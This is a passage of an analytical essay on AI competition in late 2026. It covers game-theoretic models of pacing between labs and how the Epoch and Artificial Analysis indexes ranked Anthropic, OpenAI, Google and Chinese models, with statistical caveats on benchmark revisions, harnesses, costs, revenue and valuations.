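In this example, a delay of six weeks, like Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, would rarely matter. A delay of seven months, like OpenAI's with GPT-4, would rule out pacing only for hazards below about 0.113, a small part of the range between the cut-offs. Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when firms have little to gain from pacing. Other values for a, b and g would change the numbers, and the calculation assumes that a firm responds as soon as it finds out.

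Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten or remove the delay. This works only if the rival learns what the evaluators find. An evaluator who can report only to the company, or only in general terms, does little to reassure a competitor, and OpenAI redacted part of what METR could share from their pilot.

In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news can make matters worse, but only when a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. The second model leaves out such doubts, which is why the advice seems to contradict *Racing to Ruin*. An evaluator can more easily measure how capable a rival's model is than judge whether the rival's managers would keep a promise.

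### From two firms to the real industry

The formulas require measuring safety research on the same scale as capability, and there is no agreed way to do that. As a result, nobody can say how fast the threshold is rising or whether the best AI models are already above it. Profit is also less closely tied to capability than the model assumes. OpenAI's revenue, for example, stalled even though it had a top-ranked AI model.

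In the model, both firms know the hazard, but real companies may disagree about it. If one company believed it was 0.05 a year and another believed it was 0.3, the first would want to race whatever the second promised. Independent tests of dangerous capabilities could therefore help with pacing even if they caught no cheating, by bringing the companies' estimates closer together.

Fudenberg and Koh say their argument for a ceiling extends to more than two firms, as long as each can see the others stop. But because the hazard depends on the most capable model, one company that can reach the frontier and refuses to take part is enough to put everyone at risk. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed completely, they would still have to worry about Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers.

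Firms in both models count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace at lower hazards if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. With the numbers used here, two purely profit-seeking firms facing a hazard of 0.09 a year would race, despite knowing there was a 36% chance of disaster within five years.

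## Who was ahead at the end of 2026, and by how much

In late November 2026, two of the best-known rankings differed on who was ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Anthropic led OpenAI by three points and Google by four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models know which of them is ahead, but anyone watching the real developers has to rely on rankings like these.

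### How Epoch turns many tests into one score

Tests of AI models wear out. Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, it can no longer show which one is better. The Epoch index gets around this by placing models and tests on the same scale. Each test has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score on it follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (model's index value − test's difficulty))).

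Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 150 on the index should score 50% and one at 155 should score 73%. A model at 170 should score 98.2% and one at 175 should score 99.3%. Both pairs are five points apart, but the test can separate only the first.

Epoch AI estimates all the models' values and all the tests' curves together, so a test counts as hard if models that do well on other tests do badly on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs results on at least four tests to get a value.

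Some of those results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch reduces this bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards. It is less able to correct for developers training their models to do well on popular tests, which it says can make the index overestimate some models.

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still held, a two-point lead would mean handling tasks about a third longer. Whether it does is hard to check, because METR couldn't get a robust figure even for GPT-5.6 Sol.

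Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, new test results can change the scores of old models. In one of its tables, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00. In another, Fable 5 leads by 162.48 to 161.71. Whether Anthropic took first place when it released Fable 5 in June 2026 therefore depends on the table. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro also differs, with a range almost 12 points wide in the first table and about six in the second.

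Parekh puts each leader's November model at about 174 points, and Zvi Mowshowitz also reports that Epoch had GPT-6.2 Astra matching Fable 5.2. Neither gives margins of error. If Epoch measured these models about as precisely as the best models of the summer, each score could be off by three points in either direction. Assuming the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores could be off by √(3² + 3²), or about four points. At 14 points a year, that is about three and a half months of progress, so two developers that look level on this index could easily be that far apart.

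### Seventeen leaders in 27 months

According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, first place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, so it seems that no developer can hold a lead.

But this is a count of models, so OpenAI gets a new "lead change" whenever it beats its own record. The second of Epoch's two tables lists 17 record-holders from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5, and only nine of them took the record from another company. Adding up the days between release dates gives a very different picture:

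| Company | Days in first place, February 29, 2024, to June 9, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 39 | 5% |

OpenAI's longest spell in the lead lasted 216 days, from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro came out that November. The comparison with musical chairs was therefore about half right, since the best model kept changing but usually belonged to the same company.

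Most of the changes in the lead were also small. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in the lead by scoring 0.3 points higher. The new leader's 90% interval was entirely above the old leader's in only two of the 17 changes. Both involved OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 that December. Any of the other 15 changes could be a measurement error.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. Several small gains in a row also add up to a real one, and GPT-5.5 Pro is clearly better than GPT-5. But the index usually can't show who was ahead in a particular week, which is what the headlines tend to be about.

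### New tests in the week of a launch

The Artificial Analysis index is a simpler measure, a weighted average of test scores. Anyone can follow the arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on which tests it includes.

On September 4, 2026, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index to version 4.2. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered. It added GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, and AA-Briefcase, its own test of office projects that span several weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on the new version and GPT-6 Astra second. GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

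Version 4.3 of the index followed within days. Artificial Analysis switched to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model works through typed commands, and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows. The changes affected only 15% of the index, but GPT-6 Astra was now six points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Fable 5.1 at 53, though neither company had released anything new in between.

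On the new Terminal-Bench, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. The test has a published weight of 10% in the Artificial Analysis index, so it gave Astra a 0.7-point advantage. Artificial Analysis reports the index in whole numbers, so 0.7 points can be enough to turn a narrow second place into a tie.

The advantage could be luck. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and each model attempts every task three times. Even if all 198 attempts were independent, a difference of seven percentage points would be only about 1.4 times its standard error.

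Astra's six-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol breaks down in the same way. About two of the points came from Terminal-Bench, and another two came from a drop in Astra's hallucination rate, the share of cases in which a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. According to Artificial Analysis, the rate fell from 92% to 51%, and this measure counts for 5% of the index. OpenAI could therefore have gained two points, more than many launches achieve, just by training its model to say "I don't know" more often. That improvement is useful, but most people don't have it in mind when they read that one model is more intelligent than another.

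### Whether the revisions were fair

Artificial Analysis gave good reasons for the changes. A saturated test takes up weight in the index but does little to distinguish the leading models. Private questions are harder to game, and the firm raised their share of the index from 20% to 40% in version 4.2 and to 45% in version 4.3. Meta had tuned a version of Llama 4 to Arena voters' preferences, so gaming was a real problem.

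The timing is harder to defend. The firm said it had held back changes to keep the index stable through recent major launches, but that the frontier was now moving too quickly to wait for version 5. It then changed the index twice around one of the biggest launches of the year. Nothing suggests it was favoring OpenAI, since the first revision left Anthropic in front. But when two models are this close, the choice of tests can unintentionally determine which one ranks higher.

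Private tests also have a drawback, because outsiders can't check them for bad questions and have to trust the firm's judgment more as the private share grows. Some of that judgment comes from models made by the developers being compared. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm spreads the grading across all three families to limit how much any developer's model can favor that developer's other models.

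By mid-November the index had reached version 5.0.1, with nine tests. Two tests that were not in version 4.3 make up 30% of the index, and tests that have not changed since then make up only 20%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points in September and has 57 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, apparently on the new version. The average cost per task rose from $3.26 to $6.24.

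Scores from September and November therefore can't be compared directly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 in November, nine points above its predecessor's 53 in September. If the predecessor's score of 57 on the new tests is right, five of those points were a real gain and four came from the change of tests.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model during a test, its harness, can matter even more than the choice of test. In September, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, ran OpenAI's November models with two harnesses. One was its standard harness, and the other was an adapter suited to the developer's own system. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

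| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, for $24,200 | 100%, for $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, for $5,500 | 98.2%, for $1,500 |

Astra scored 30 percentage points higher with the adapter than in the standard test, at a sixth of the cost. The adapter also cut Astra's lead over Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, from 15 points to less than two.

The higher score matters to customers who can use the adapter, because it measures how well the product works for them, but comparing OpenAI with Anthropic or Google requires the score from the standard harness. Setting OpenAI's 100% beside a rival's standard score would be as misleading as Google's 2023 comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4.

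The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models and outside puzzles. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, on 100 software repair tasks. Better tools, context and feedback raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5% without any change to the model.

### The launches of November 9 to 18

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. TecAdmin (2026) collected the dates and prices from the companies' own pages:

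| Date in November 2026 | Model | Developer | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 and $40 |
| 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $2 and $10, doubling on December 1 |
| 12 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | $1.50 and $7.50 |
| 16 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | $1.50 and $4.50 |
| 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 and $40 |
| 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 and $10 |
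| 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3 and $15 |

Google seems to have led just before Fable 5.2 came out, but only while most customers couldn't buy its model, Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 "moved past" Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. Carbon went on general sale on November 10, the day after Fable 5.2. Until then, Google had offered it only in a preview for people who defend computer networks.

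After the launches, Fable 5.2 led the index at 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Neon at 61, with Carbon slightly below Neon. The figure for Neon comes from Google, which pointed out that it placed the model third overall.

Several of the tests behind these scores are small, and one has only 40 problems, so luck could affect the totals. If the tasks are treated as a sample of all those Artificial Analysis might have chosen, a rough calculation gives each model's total a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, leaving out AA-Briefcase, which is scored differently. The gap between two models would then have a standard error of up to about two points if their errors were independent. Because the models take the same tests, some of the error cancels out, so Fable 5.2's three-point lead may well be real, but the one-point gap between OpenAI and Google means very little.

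### What a lead costs

Most of these models have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. Fable 5.2 scores 65 only at the highest setting, max. One step down, at xhigh, it scores 62, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic therefore leads this index only for customers who pay for max effort.

That can be expensive, as the previous pair of models shows. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both had 53 points and the same list price of $10 and $50 per million tokens. But Fable wrote about 78,000 tokens per task and Astra about 27,000, so a task cost $7.63 with Fable and $3.26 with Astra. At its lowest effort setting, Astra cost 82 cents a task but scored lower.

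To account for the trade-off between cost and score, Artificial Analysis identifies a frontier of models whose scores no other model matches for less money. In September, all five of Astra's effort settings were on it. So OpenAI was well ahead for buyers who considered cost, though it was tied with Anthropic on score alone.

OpenAI made a similar argument in November with charts that show its models reaching most scores at far lower cost than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI chose the charts, and that one is comically extreme because it shows Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting. He also places Astra on the cost frontier of the independent index, so the cost advantage appears real even if the charts exaggerate it.

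Prices were also falling. Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. Eight days later, OpenAI also made a 20% cut, giving GPT-6.2 Astra the same price as Fable 5.2. OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, but both companies would have felt the same pressure from Google and Alibaba.

An average also hides what each model is good at. In September, Fable 5.1 was better on AA-Briefcase and scientific programming, while Astra was better at terminal work, office workflows and long documents. In November, Anthropic's own table showed Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics test where the previous best was 20%. A customer with a specific task would learn more from the test closest to that task than from either index.

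### How far behind open and Chinese models were

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

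The two averages describe different groups of models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and some American companies publish theirs. The averages also cover different years. The longer period includes the early days after ChatGPT's release, when the leading American models were new and other developers had only begun to respond.

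The open-weight figures don't fit each other very well either. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should take almost seven months to close, not four. This may be because the gap changes a lot from day to day. On July 15, 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch's trend table was GLM-5.2, 10.5 points behind Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the gap to 5.2 points. An average over release days will be much lower than an average over all days.

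There is also more than one reasonable way to count the months. One can start from the newest record-holder that the follower beat, from the first model that still beats it, or from the gap in points. Epoch's table gives these lags for three well-known Chinese models:

| Model and release date | Since the newest record-holder it beat | Since the first model that beats it | Gap in points, at 14 a year |
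|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 10.4 months | 8.5 months | 10.7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 months | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

R1 is the best example of how the size of the gap depends on which models are compared. When it was released, it scored above o1-mini, which was four months old, and below o1, which was one month old. Someone could truthfully put China's lag at one month to show that it had nearly caught up, or at four months to reassure Americans.

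Four months looks a little low as the average lag for open-weight models in 2026, even by the shortest of these counts. Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out between 4.4 and 6.9 months after the first closed model that beat them. Epoch may have counted differently or used an earlier edition of its scores.

China's measured gap also depends on which developer is used to represent it. DeepSeek had become famous for staying close to the leaders, but its gap to the best model grew from three points with R1 to more than 12 with V4 Pro. By then another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was ahead of it. Tracking only DeepSeek would have suggested that China was falling behind in the spring of 2026, but the gap was much smaller when measured using the best Chinese model at any given time.

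The true gap may be somewhat larger than all of these figures. Epoch says there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, which would make these models look closer to the frontier than they are. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models.

Open-weight models sometimes led on cost. In September, GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, but a task cost 25 cents with GLM-5.3-Flash and $1.40 with GPT-5.6 Terra. A business that doesn't need the best model might consider Z.ai the leader.

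### Revenue, and two figures for OpenAI

Anthropic was clearly ahead in sales, with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, 70% more than OpenAI's. It also lost far less money. Its operating loss was about $567 million, compared with $13.5 billion for OpenAI, according to an investor's essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI's figure includes stock compensation for staff, and the two companies' accounts may not be fully comparable, but accounting differences are unlikely to explain a 24-fold gap.

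For the autumn, Parekh's figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue conflicts with the Wall Street Journal's $50 billion.

The third-quarter results help to explain the difference. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in three months is an average rate of $40 billion a year. Pejic says both companies were growing by roughly 50% a quarter. At that pace, OpenAI's annual rate would have reached about $49 billion by the end of September. The Journal's figure for the end of November is almost the same, which suggests that OpenAI's growth stalled in October and November.

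The $70 billion figure also makes sense as a forecast, since OpenAI would have reached it shortly before Christmas if it had kept growing by 50% a quarter. The two figures probably differ because this one was produced before people noticed that growth had stalled, and the other afterward. Different definitions of annualized revenue might also explain part of the difference.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue implies a rate of about $83 billion at the end of September, but Parekh gives $81 billion for late November. Either Anthropic's growth had stalled too, or the $81 billion figure was some weeks old when he published it. If it was out of date, Anthropic's revenue lead was larger than the comparison with OpenAI's $50 billion suggests.

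### Did GPT-6.2 cause the shortfall?

The Journal's sources blamed much of OpenAI's shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. The reception was mixed. Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. At Every, a company with a 30-person team that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested Astra switched to it. People working on difficult mathematics were much happier with it, and some said it had finished things that Claude Opus 5.5 could not. Altman wrote that OpenAI had more work to do "on making the models nice to work with".

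These reactions come mostly from people who post about AI models, so they don't represent OpenAI's customers. But they show how a model can share first place on Epoch's index and still disappoint its users. A model scores well on the tests by solving the stated problem, but a user may need it to work out what the problem is.

But the dates don't fit the sources' explanation very well. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, so it had been on sale for only 13 days at the end of the month. If the estimate above is right, revenue had hardly grown since the end of September. OpenAI ended November nearly 20%, or roughly $12 billion, below an internal outlook of a little over $60 billion. For the launch to explain even half of that gap, the company would have to have expected it to add about $6 billion of annualized revenue in under two weeks. That isn't impossible, because sales had surged after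 GPT-6, but it seems more likely that the quarter was already going badly and the disappointing launch failed to reverse that.

The way OpenAI released GPT-6.2 may also have limited the model's effect on revenue, good or bad. Paying subscribers could use it in Codex and in a workplace version of ChatGPT, but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so many of them may not have known about it.

### What the stock market thought of Anthropic

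According to Pejic, Anthropic's November listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had expected, and raised $107 billion including a private placement. It was the largest stock market debut in history. Parekh put its market value at about $1.2 trillion by Thanksgiving week. The shares then rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week, which would take the value to about $1.6 trillion.

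Anthropic's shares fell by a fifth after the listing and then rose by a third in one week. Pejic gives two reasons for the rise, neither of them a new ranking of AI models. The first was news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards, which is some evidence of capability. The second was that the shares joined a large stock index, which obliges many funds to buy them whatever their managers think of Claude. The share price is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's lead.

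OpenAI was still private, with a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Parekh treats that as the value set by its last private round and calls OpenAI and Anthropic roughly even. But the round was apparently not finished. According to Huxiu, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had firm commitments for only about $11 billion by December 1. It had also postponed its listing until the first half of 2027. OpenAI's valuation was therefore partly an asking price, while investors were already buying Anthropic's shares at a valuation of $1.2 trillion.

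### Investors' market shares and the two-company race

Pejic writes that Anthropic takes 55% of business spending on language model APIs, nearly double its rival's share. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor whose earlier figures OpenAI had disputed. Anthropic's lead is believable because it agrees with the revenue figures, but the exact share is less reliable.

The measure also overstates Anthropic's position for a reason unrelated to Menlo's interests. As Pejic himself points out, Google sells much of its AI to businesses as part of Google Workspace and Google Cloud, and that spending isn't counted as payments for a model.

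He uses it to argue that the race has come down to Anthropic and Google. The essay on Huxiu similarly concludes that Google has begun to take back the lead, citing the low cost of Google's own chips. Both writers are mainly predicting who can afford to continue. That is a reasonable question about OpenAI, which expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, but their predictions don't show who had the best models in November, when OpenAI was level with Anthropic on one index and marginally ahead of Google on the other.

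Parekh's pairing of Anthropic and OpenAI fits Epoch's scores, but a gap of one point on the Artificial Analysis index is a poor reason to leave Google out. In October, Benaich, an investor in other AI companies, had described a three-company race, with Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index and Google first among Arena's voters. His description fits the scores after the November launches better than either two-company version.
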